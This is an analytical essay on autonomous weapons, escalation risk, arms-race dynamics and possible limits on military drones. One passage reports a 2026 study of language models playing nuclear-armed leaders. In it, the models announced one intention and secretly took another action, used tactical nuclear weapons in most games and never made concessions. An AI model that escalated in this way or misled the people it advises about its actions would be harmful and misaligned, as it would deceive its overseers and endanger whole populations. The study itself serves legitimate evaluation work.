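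Trump said that having "nobody in the drone" had made a big difference. The drone had cost about $130 million, so a low price does not explain why the loss was tolerable.

This is good evidence that the absence of a crew can help a leader step back from an attack. But Trump had first approved the strikes, so the loss of a machine was nearly enough to cause one. He also cited the expected Iranian deaths as a reason for calling them off. If the general had told him that the strikes would kill nobody, he might have gone ahead.

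### When nobody knows whether an attack was intended

A government that loses a ship to a rival's drone has to guess whether the rival ordered the attack. NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, distinguishes two ways such a crisis can grow. Accidental escalation starts with an unintended event, such as a drone mistaking a coastguard vessel for a warship. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts deliberately, but its rival sees the act as more hostile than the government expected.

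Both could happen with autonomous weapons. The best-known attempt to study this with human players is the war game in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with Wong, describes the scenario, in which China dominates its region, the US, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it, and all sides have autonomous systems.

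The speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. A rival could easily misread that signal, because a force preparing to attack might make the same change. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. For example, when a ship turns away, a captain may recognise that it is backing down, but software trained to find ships may detect only that it is still within range.

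The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Sinking a crewed ship means killing sailors, and the attacker knows that the sailors' country will probably respond. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found after the loss of a drone helps limit escalation, but it may also make attacking drones more tempting.

RAND called its study exploratory, and its evidence on escalation comes from one wargame. The weapons were imaginary, so the outcome depended on assumptions about how they would behave. The game therefore shows that fast machines could plausibly draw their owners into escalation, but not how often they would.

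People can cause the same confusion by attacking without orders, so autonomous weapons would be an additional source of unauthorised attacks. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy said that if the Soviets fired on more planes, the US should destroy the missile sites in Cuba from the air. He waited, and the crisis ended without those strikes.

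Uncertainty about an incident can also give both sides a way out if they want to avoid war. A government can accept the explanation that an attack was a malfunction, and one that loses a drone in secret may be able to say nothing, which is much harder when a pilot has been captured.

This works only if the explanation is believable. Suppose one drone attack in five is a malfunction. If the drones' owner claims a malfunction after every attack, the chance that the claim is true stays at one in five, so the rival learns nothing from it. If the owner claims a malfunction after every real one but after only half of its deliberate attacks, the chance rises to one in three. A hotline can carry the claim faster, but the rival still has to decide whether to believe it. Withdrawing the remaining drones would be more convincing, because a government planning further attacks would be reluctant to do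 it.

### Language models in charge of states

Several researchers have studied escalation by having language models play national leaders. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. An early version used 107 experts. Payne reports that the models were much more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how researchers described the scenario. Both studies used models that are now old.

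Payne's own study, from February 2026, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led nuclear-armed powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

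Every game included nuclear threats or displays by at least one side. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose one of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Two results are relevant to the worries about time and unclear signals. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every one and won six out of eight. The simulation also created accidents by sometimes replacing a model's chosen action with a more violent one and telling only that model. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate attacks.

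Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and an accident pushed it to the top. (Some of the paper's notes say that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but its main text and results attribute both cases to accidents.)

These numbers are small. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other scenario details. The instructions gave one leader a risk-tolerant personality, and every game had a winner. Both may have encouraged aggression. No human players faced the same scenarios, so the study can't show whether people would have done better. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

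Even a perfect version of this experiment would provide very little evidence about weapons. The software in a Ukrainian attack drone follows a truck in a camera image and plays no part in decisions to negotiate or declare war. Whether a language model picks nuclear strikes or behaves peacefully in a game, the result therefore gives no reason to expect a drone's guidance software to escalate or to consider the drone safe.

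The games are more relevant to software that advises people. Payne notes that defence ministries are already exploring AI for crisis decisions, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that planners will rely on fragile recommendations they can't inspect. Maven's language models rank targets, which is still very different from recommending a war. But if a ministry wants a model to suggest responses in a crisis, it should test the model with and without deadlines, because GPT-5.2 would have looked much safer if Payne had tested it only without them. The ministry should also check whether the model ever recommends a concession.

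### How a smaller war can draw in great powers

The worst escalation would be a war between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues describe how a smaller war could lead to one by multiplying four factors:

**Risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those with dangerous escalation × (1 − share that the powers then calm down)**

These invented numbers illustrate the model. Suppose there are ten smaller wars in a decade, great powers back opposing sides in 30 per cent of them, and 20 per cent of those escalate into dangerous crises. If the powers calm 95 per cent of these crises, the expected number of great-power wars is 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.03 a decade.

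Suppose that AI changes each of the last three factors a little. Great powers get involved in 40 per cent of the wars, 30 per cent of those escalate, and the powers calm 90 per cent of the crises. The result is 0.12, four times as high. The fall from 95 to 90 per cent doubles the risk by itself, because the share of crises that the powers fail to calm rises from 5 to 10 per cent.

Kempkey and colleagues think AI could worsen all three factors. Drones make it cheaper to help one side in a foreign war and easier to deny doing so. An autonomous weapon in such a war could attack a great power's ship by mistake. AI-generated disinformation could make it harder for governments to find out what happened while they try to calm the crisis. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute case, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels could bring in the US through its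 defence treaty with the Philippines.

The history is more reassuring. During the Cold War, the superpowers supported opposing sides in dozens of wars, and none led to a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the risk was serious and the superpowers kept managing it, sometimes barely. The superpowers had lines of communication and hours to decide, they understood each other's nuclear red lines, and proxies gave them some distance from the fighting.

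The fact that none of these wars became a superpower war makes a high risk per war unlikely, but it is weak evidence for telling a low risk from a moderate one. If there were 36 such wars and each had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war, the chance that none would do so would still be about 16 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would be about 70 per cent.

The four factors may also be connected. Governments often use proxies to avoid a direct war, so more involvement could come with more restraint. Russia pursued its aims in eastern Ukraine through proxies from 2014, and the confrontation became much larger after it invaded openly in 2022. If AI makes covert support easier, some governments may choose it over sending their own armies. AI could also improve early warning and help governments manage crises.

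Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the risk of great-power war through this route is "somewhat likely" to rise, but that the increase may be small. They are more confident about the direction of the change than its size, and the evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion.

### What the 2026 war with Iran adds

The war with Iran gives only limited support to these theories. US forces attacked 1,000 targets on the first day, which shows how much damage a prepared attacker can do before the other side responds, and the first-strike argument depends on that advantage. But the US chose the date, and there is no public evidence that its leaders attacked because they feared an Iranian strike within hours or because software left them no time to think.

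The evidence that drones make force politically easier to use is no clearer. The US used one-way attack drones in its first attacks, but it also used crewed aircraft and ships, and Iranian drones killed American service members. Showing that drones made the war possible would require evidence that the White House would have refused to fight with crewed forces alone. President Trump called off a strike on Iran in 2019 after the US lost a drone, but went to war with Iran seven years later, which suggests that political aims matter more than drones do.

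People dispute whether the strike on the school in Minab was an error or a war crime, which makes it a real example of unclear intentions. But the strike happened after the war had started, so it can't show that confusion about a machine turned a crisis into a war. Iran's drone attacks on the Gulf states widened the conflict, but Iran launched them on purpose.

### Which claims have the best evidence

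The table ranks the claims from best to worst supported.

| Claim | Best evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Governments use force more readily when it puts no crew at risk | Studies of American leaders, officials and the public | Fairly good for limited attacks |
| Governments retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew | Seven war games, a survey of 158 officers, and the incidents of 2015 and 2019 | Fairly good for remotely piloted drones |
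| Rivals misread what an autonomous weapon does, and the crisis grows | RAND's game and the unauthorised shootdown over Cuba | Limited, with no known crisis that such a weapon caused |
| Fast weapons push leaders to strike first | Sound reasoning and a history of false alarms | Weak, with no known case involving AI weapons |
| AI makes smaller wars more likely to draw great powers into direct war | Kempkey and colleagues' model, against a Cold War record of zero | Very weak on the size of any effect |

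The two best-supported claims have opposite implications for escalation, and together they support Lin-Greenberg's view that drones bring more incidents but less escalation from each. They give much less support to the fear that force that is politically easy to use leads to large wars. That could change as autonomous weapons replace remotely piloted ones, because a government may easily forgive the loss of its own drone but find an attack by someone else's very hard to accept.

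The ranking reflects the strength of the evidence rather than the degree of danger. A pre-emptive attack between nuclear powers could kill millions, so even a small increase in its probability could outweigh the benefit of avoiding many clashes over drones. An assessor should therefore look closely at any weapon that threatens a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate, such as drones that track its mobile missile launchers, even though no such weapon is known to have started a war.

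## Why rivals keep building

A government can expect AI weapons to make war worse and still buy them, because it fears facing a rival that has them. Political scientists call this the security dilemma: one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, so it arms in response. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre takes up the political scientist Charles Glaser's question of why it is bad to make a rival less secure if an insecure rival may be easier to deter.

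When a state builds a new weapon and its rival responds by building its own, both may spend heavily and end up with the same balance of power, or they may make war worse. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained a significant advantage.

Competition over speed could push rivals to keep automating their weapons. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the US should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. If the US responded by automating more, its competitors would have the same reason to automate further.

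### Two games

Two small games show when fear of a rival makes building the best choice. In each, two states decide whether to build autonomous weapons or hold back. Each outcome has a score for each state, and a higher score is better. The scores are invented, and their order matters more than their exact values.

| Choices | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
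| One builds alone | 4 for the builder, 1 for the other | 3 for the builder, 1 for the other |
| Both build | 2 each | 2 each |

In the first game, a state whose rival restrains gets 4 points by building and 3 by restraining. If the rival builds, the state gets 2 by building and 1 by restraining. Building is better by one point whatever the rival does, so both states build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

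In the second game, a state whose rival restrains does better by restraining too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If the rival builds, building is still better. The right choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will restrain:

**Average result of restraining = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p**

**Average result of building = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p**

Restraint has the higher average payoff when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p*, the chance that the rival also restrains, is above 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, restraint gives 2.8 on average and building gives 2.6, while at 40 per cent restraint gives 2.2 and building 2.4. Two governments that would both prefer a world without the weapons can therefore end up building them because each doubts that the other will hold back, and each will then see the other's factories as proof that it was right to build.

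### What inspection can and can't settle

In the second game, good information is enough. Suppose a government thinks its rival is only 40 per cent likely to be showing restraint. Inspectors would find a secret programme 80 per cent of the time and would never report one that didn't exist. Out of 100 such cases, the rival would be showing restraint in 40 and building undetected in 12. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability that the rival is showing restraint rises to 40 out of 52, or 77 per cent, which makes restraint the better choice. The inspections don't have to be perfect, but both governments need this confidence.

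In the first game, even perfect inspection is not enough by itself to stop a government from building. A government that is certain its rival is holding back still gets 4 by building, because it takes the lead, and 3 by holding back too.

Inspection helps in the first game if cheating is punished once discovered. Suppose the game repeats every year, and each state holds back until it sees the other building, then builds permanently. A state caught cheating after one year scores 4 that year and 2 in each later year. After three years it has 8 points, while a state that held back along with its rival has 9. If discovery takes three years, the cheating state has 12 points by then and doesn't fall behind until the seventh year. Few leaders plan that far ahead, particularly if they expect a war before then.

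### Which game states are in

The games differ mainly in whether building alone is better than mutual restraint. That depends on how large a lead the weapon gives, how long the lead lasts, what the weapon costs, and how much of the harm falls on the builder, for example when armed groups copy the design or an incident escalates.

Leads in drone technology can be short. The surveillance drones that KrattWorks sent to Ukraine became obsolete within three months. In peacetime, a three-month lead may not be worth the money or the risk, which would favour the second game. In a war, three months of better hit rates could save a town, so Russia and Ukraine are probably in the first game while they are fighting.

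Ukraine may even prefer that both sides build drones. Under an agreement to give them up, Ukraine would lose its best counter to Russia's superior artillery, so it would find the deal unattractive even with perfect inspection.

The US and China are harder to classify. They are not at war with each other, and both would suffer if their drones started a war by accident. But if either government believes that autonomous weapons would decide a battle for Taiwan, it will value a lead in them highly. Each also has other possible enemies to arm against. And neither knows how the other ranks the outcomes, so a government that would willingly show restraint may look to the other as if it wants to get ahead.

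### The American programmes

The US started Replicator in August 2023. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said the aim was for China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every morning and conclude that "today is not the day". According to the Belfer Center, more than 30 companies had won contracts by late 2024, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defence contractors. A second phase, announced in September 2024, aimed to counter small enemy drones.

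The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), a memo from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 9 January, went much further. Hegseth orders the military to become an "AI-first" force. He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins", and writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. He wants the military to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law.

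Hegseth in effect assumes the first game. He writes about staying ahead of adversaries and, at least in the published text, never considers whether they might restrain themselves if the US did. He may be right about them, but a rival who reads the memo has less reason to expect American restraint, and in the second game the rival's choice depends on that expectation.

Replicator has become part of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), for which the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion in the 2027 financial year, up from $225.9 million, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. That is about 237 times as much. However, a Pentagon official said the request combines all spending on uncrewed systems for the first time, including training and maintenance, and that the group could take up to five years to spend it. A fairer comparison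 may be with the more than $13 billion that The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* gives for autonomous systems in an earlier request. That would make the increase about fourfold, although the two totals may not cover the same things.

Congress has not yet provided the money. The administration wanted to pay for the drones through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by simple majority. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated", and a Senate committee's bill offered an additional $3 billion for DAWG through the ordinary budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 6 per cent of the request. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in mid-October. By 23 November, Chris Coons,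 the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, thought Congress had run out of time for reconciliation, according to Beinart (2026) in *Coons*.

This was mostly a dispute about how to pay for the weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports more spending on drones but calls for steady annual increases instead of one-time payments. In June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, raised the possibility of giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones, according to Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*.

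### China's parade and the American response

In September 2025, China held a parade in Beijing where it showed several drone models that could fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. American defence and intelligence officials told reporters the Pentagon then concluded that its programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind China's. They pushed US companies to speed up. In March 2026, the American company Anduril began making a similar aircraft, the Fury, at a new factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap.

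The Chinese parade probably explains only part of this episode, even though it looks like a textbook security dilemma. Anduril could hardly have planned, built and staffed a factory in the six months after the parade, so the parade may have brought production forward without causing it. Parades also show what a government wants foreigners to see, and the aircraft may work less well than they look. The officials who described the gap were unnamed, and they belong to institutions that benefit from larger budgets.

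China can likewise cite US weapons as a reason to build its own, since Replicator came two years before the parade and its stated target was China. The Belfer Center predicted that Replicator would worsen the security dilemma, and that a race could favour China because of its industrial capacity, commercial drone makers and lower costs. Beijing has drawn private technology firms into military work under its policy of civil-military fusion. Some researchers think China spends about as much on military AI as the US does, but both countries classify parts of their budgets, and The Indian Express reports that it is unclear who is ahead.

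Secrecy makes the problem worse in either game. If each side prepares for the worst plausible estimate of the other's arsenal, both can build more than they would if they knew the truth. A Chinese embassy spokesman said that China had proposed international rules and wanted a "prudent and responsible attitude". China could easily say this whatever its intentions, so Washington has little reason to change its estimate of *p*.

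### Production in Russia and Ukraine

In 2014, long before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian military planners set a goal of making 30 per cent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. An armed uncrewed vehicle that Russia tested in Syria in 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets.

The war in Ukraine has increased production more than the plan did. Russia and Ukraine now make millions of drones, and Russia fits even the cheap Molniya with terminal guidance. Russian developers have also added autonomous targeting features to the Lancet, which originally needed a human pilot.

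Drone production totals are a poor guide to the number of autonomous weapons, because most of the drones still have pilots. A factory can make the same airframe with or without software that picks targets. A rival who counts airframes or watches deliveries by satellite can't tell how many are autonomous, so it is safest for his own forces to assume that many are.

### Whether this is an arms race

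Hegseth's memo refers to an "AI arms race", but Scharre argues that the term is wrong. He follows the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of the pressure between them. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year normal, whereas spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 per cent. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for American military AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use the technology best.

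The administration's 2027 budget request would have tested Scharre's argument if Congress had accepted it. The request was for about $1.45 trillion for defence, including $53.6 billion for drones, or 3.7 per cent. Adding the $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure would bring the share to nearly 7 per cent. But the Senate committee's bill has only $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, about 0.6 per cent of its total, so Scharre's point about the US still holds. These percentages are inexact, since many drones use no AI and other programmes contain AI spending that these lines leave out.

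Others object to the word "arms". Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, compares AI to electricity, and nobody talks about an electricity arms race. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that profit drives most AI development and that the leading companies don't build weapons. Both points apply well to language models and logistics software but poorly to the Molniya, because it is a weapon, and Russia and Ukraine each study the other's drones and change their own in response.

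Scharre thinks the competition is unsafe. He compares the pursuit of speed to evolution, in which predators and prey both get faster and neither gains on the other. He also fears that belief in a race will lead militaries to skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000, that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

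The choice of term matters for policy. A cap on budgets could slow the competition if it were mainly about spending, but if it is about adoption, a military could stay within the cap and still hand over more decisions to software each year.

### What slows adoption

Buying a weapon is much easier than learning to fight with it. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Steckler (2026) examines what holds American forces back from adopting AI, using autonomous drones as his example. A former army aviation officer, he interviewed people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, industry and universities. He finds that most military AI still does narrow jobs, such as processing data for intelligence and targeting, and that drones still need a lot of help from pilots. He writes that AI made the American air strikes on Iran faster and more numerous,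 but that this brought no strategic success.

Steckler blames entrenched habits, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base. A major war with China would remove many of these obstacles, because political leaders would approve money and shorten reviews. But mass production would still need replacements for Chinese components, and those replacements don't yet exist. The military would also have to redesign its training, units and supply chains around the new drones.

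This is good evidence that a government doesn't get a new kind of force as soon as it decides to build one. The Belfer Center reached a similar view in its study of Taiwan, estimating that the fully autonomous weapons it considered were at least five years away. Slow adoption gives governments time to negotiate or change course.

But Steckler draws a different lesson. If the US waits until a war starts, he warns, it may be too late to adapt, so it should train people and invest in production now. China's planners can apply the same reasoning to their own forces. The slower a country is to adopt a weapon, the earlier it has to start, and an early start looks threatening to a rival. (Steckler also wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing and oversight without gutting them, partly because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust. On that point, caution and military effectiveness agree.)

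### When one supplier refuses

A company can hold back even when its government won't. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over its language model Claude shows how much effect such a refusal can have.

According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth's January memo then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in all AI services contracts within 180 days. On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which stopped contractors from using its products in their work for the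 department.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, ruling that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block work the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says that Congress wrote the law for hostile foreign actors and that the judges have stretched it to cover almost any contractor.

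Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly important legal question. Two days later the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to take the case because it had reversed similar rulings before. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, but other parts of the federal government can still use it.

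The refusal has probably caused the Pentagon some delay and trouble, but it can still get language models. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions plans to put Grok, a competing model from Elon Musk's xAI, on both classified and unclassified networks. Hegseth's memo also requires systems whose parts the military can replace quickly, which reduces every supplier's bargaining power. Similarly, when Google left Project Maven, Palantir took its place.

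When several suppliers are good enough, the buyer goes without only if all of them refuse. If three suppliers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is one in eight. The companies' decisions are unlikely to be independent, though. One firm's refusal could encourage staff elsewhere to demand the same limits, while the designation discourages refusal by showing other firms what they might lose by refusing. Suppliers therefore face something like the first game, in which each loses business by holding back while the others sell.

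Anthropic's limits also apply only to uses of Claude. The guidance software in Ukrainian and Russian attack drones comes from other developers and runs on small onboard computers, so Anthropic's refusal has no direct effect on those weapons. It may have a larger effect on the rules, because the dispute made the terms of a military AI contract public and forced judges to rule on them. A company may also have moral reasons to refuse work that a competitor will then do, but refusing doesn't prevent the weapon from being built.

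### What makes reversal costly

Once a military has fielded a weapon, giving it up costs more than never having built it.

DAWG planned to spend most heavily in its early years and then cut back to a level that would keep production lines open. That makes sense for a military that may need to expand output in a war, but it also means the government keeps buying drones partly to preserve the ability to make them. The Senate committee warned that multiyear contracts without enough regular funding lock up a growing share of the budget and leave the Pentagon less able to adapt.

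Combat data lasts longer than the weapons. Hegseth counts data from two decades of operations among America's main advantages, and Ukraine and Russia are collecting footage that can be used to train future models. A state that scrapped its drones could keep the data and rebuild much faster than a newcomer. Disarming is therefore less risky for that state, but its promise to disarm is also less reassuring to a rival.

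Armies reorganise around the weapons they have. Ukraine couldn't withdraw the drones that cover its thinly held front without finding soldiers to replace them. New organisations also create people whose careers depend on the weapon. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth proposed the command in early October 2026 and that two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it.

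Once a weapon has been exported or copied, its original builder can no longer end its production alone. If Iran stopped making Shaheds, Russia would still have the Geran and the US would still have LUCAS.

Mutual restraint saves a state less money once it has bought defences against a rival's drones. It can't safely scrap its jammers and interceptors when the rival promises to disarm, particularly if other countries and armed groups have drones too. The defences also give the rival a reason to improve its weapons. Russian jamming, for example, gave Ukraine a reason to improve its guidance software.

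The second game accounts for these losses by assuming that both states have already built and that a state loses *c* points if it gives up its weapons. Restraint now gives 1 + 3*p* − *c*, while continuing to build still gives 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is above (1 + *c*) ÷ 2.

| Cost of giving up the weapons (*c*) | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 50% |
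| 0.5 | Above 75% |
| 0.8 | Above 90% |
| 1 or more | Restraint is never better |

If the loss is more than one point, the second game becomes the first, and inspection alone can no longer resolve it. Two states that could have avoided the weapons through mutual trust may be unable to give them up later, even if they trust each other.

That makes the weapons hard to reverse, but not inevitable. Most of the loss from reversal occurs once, while the benefits of restraint recur every year. Spread over ten years, a loss of 2 points is 0.2 a year, and the required probability falls to 60 per cent. Reversal can therefore be worthwhile for a government that expects a long peace, even when it would not be for one that expects war next year.

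Governments also make these decisions one at a time, and some are still easy to change. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to be established by October 2027, but in early December 2026 it had no commander and its support in Congress looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Congress could refuse to create it now with little disruption. Closing it in ten years would mean moving its staff, rewriting war plans and persuading a four-star general that the post is no longer needed.

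## Limits that can be designed, bought or agreed

A government that depends on a weapon may refuse to give it up but still accept limits on what it does. Engineers can build a limit into the design, a buyer can make it a condition of purchase, and states can agree on it. Three questions help to judge any limit:

1. Which pressure does it slow? It may restrain speed, reach or durability, or ease the competition behind all three.
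2. What does it cost the side that adopts it?
3. Can a rival check it?

Checking compliance matters most when a limit makes states give up a lot. States have little reason to cheat when they give up almost nothing, but a limit that could lose them a battle needs very good checks.

| Limit | Pressure it slows | Cost to the side that adopts it | Whether a rival can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on time and area | Reach | Missed targets and more launches | Partly, from where and when attacks happen |
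| Military objects only | Reach into places where civilians live | Other targets need a pilot | Partly, from what the weapons hit |
| Self-deactivation | Durability after the fighting has moved on | Usually low | Yes, by testing samples, if the mechanism is physical |
| Recall | Durability without control | High under heavy jamming | Partly, from radios in wreckage |
| Human approval for attacks on people | Speed | Low with a cable, high if jammers cut the link | Rarely |
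| Tests and senior review | Speed of adoption | Delay | Only if the buyer publishes the results |
| Contracts that reward reliability | Demand for speed alone | Low | Rarely, but the buyer benefits anyway |
| A binding treaty | Fear of falling behind | Depends on its terms | Only as well as the limits it contains |
| Hotlines and advance notice | Escalation after an incident | Low in peacetime | Largely, because the rival takes part |

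### A drone with 30 minutes and a marked area

Suppose an army wants a drone that finds and attacks military trucks by itself. The designers let it attack only inside a marked area of 4 by 5 kilometres, and only for 30 minutes after launch. Then it disarms itself and lands. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The limit mainly restricts reach. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can cover 50 kilometres in half an hour, so with only the half-hour time limit it could attack anywhere in an area of nearly 7,900 square kilometres. The marked area reduces this to 20 square kilometres.

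The time limit keeps the commander's information current. If a civilian vehicle enters the area every two hours on average, at random times, the chance that at least one enters is about 22 per cent in 30 minutes and 95 per cent in six hours.

The army would lose this benefit if it launched 12 drones in a row. Together they would cover six hours, raising the chance of a civilian vehicle entering back to 95 per cent. The time limit therefore helps only if somebody looks at the area before each launch and is free to call off the launch.

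The drawback is that a convoy arriving in the 31st minute gets through, and watching a road for six hours takes 12 drones, when one that could wait might have been enough. Jamming restricts the drone further. If it loses satellite navigation and its estimate of its position could be wrong by 400 metres, a cautious design keeps it 400 metres inside every edge of its permitted area. That leaves 3.2 by 4.2 kilometres, a third less than before. If the possible error grows large enough, the drone has to stop attacking. A commander on an empty stretch of front may find these limits too restrictive, but near a town they are probably worth accepting.

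A rival can't see the timer or the map, because both are software. It can record where and when attacks happen, but it would need to know the limits for each flight to tell whether an attack broke them, and announcing those limits would tell truck drivers which road to avoid. The army could give a neutral body a sealed record before each launch, to be opened after a disputed strike. This could expose a violation, unless the army had left that launch out of the records. Inspectors could more easily check that the battery is small, but a small battery only limits flying time, and a drone that lands beside a road and waits uses little power.

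An army operating near civilians could sensibly adopt this limit on its own, but the limit would be a poor basis for a treaty that relied on inspection.

### Trucks, soldiers and lost links

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants two limits on what autonomous weapons may attack. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or that a person's presence can trigger. All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers.

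This rule would have prohibited the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, if software did choose the final target there, because a propane tank is not military by nature. Supply trucks are harder to classify. An army truck would probably qualify as a target, but a civilian lorry full of shells would not, and a drone's camera can't see the cargo. An army that attacks supply convoys with autonomous drones would have to leave such lorries to pilots, which would give its enemy a reason to use more civilian lorries.

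A rule that a person must approve every attack on people hampers a force least where a cable can connect the weapon to its operator, and most where jamming cuts the link. The rule need not slow defence against incoming missiles, because they have nobody on board. This matters because air defence allows so little time, as Singapore argued in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript. A navy could let its guns fire automatically at missiles and require approval for anything that might carry a crew. The main risk is that the system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot did with the British Tornado.

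Recall conflicts with durability more directly than any other design limit. One compromise is to let a weapon that loses contact finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen, but not pick a new one. This would keep terminal guidance and most of its protection against jamming, but would rule out sending a drone with no link to look for trucks 150 kilometres behind the front.

### What a buyer can require

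The Pentagon's main rule on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, allows them to attack without human approval, subject to conditions, though it is often described as a ban. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which they may do by deciding when and where to activate the weapon. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area they intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. The drone given 30 minutes and a marked area would fit this rule well.

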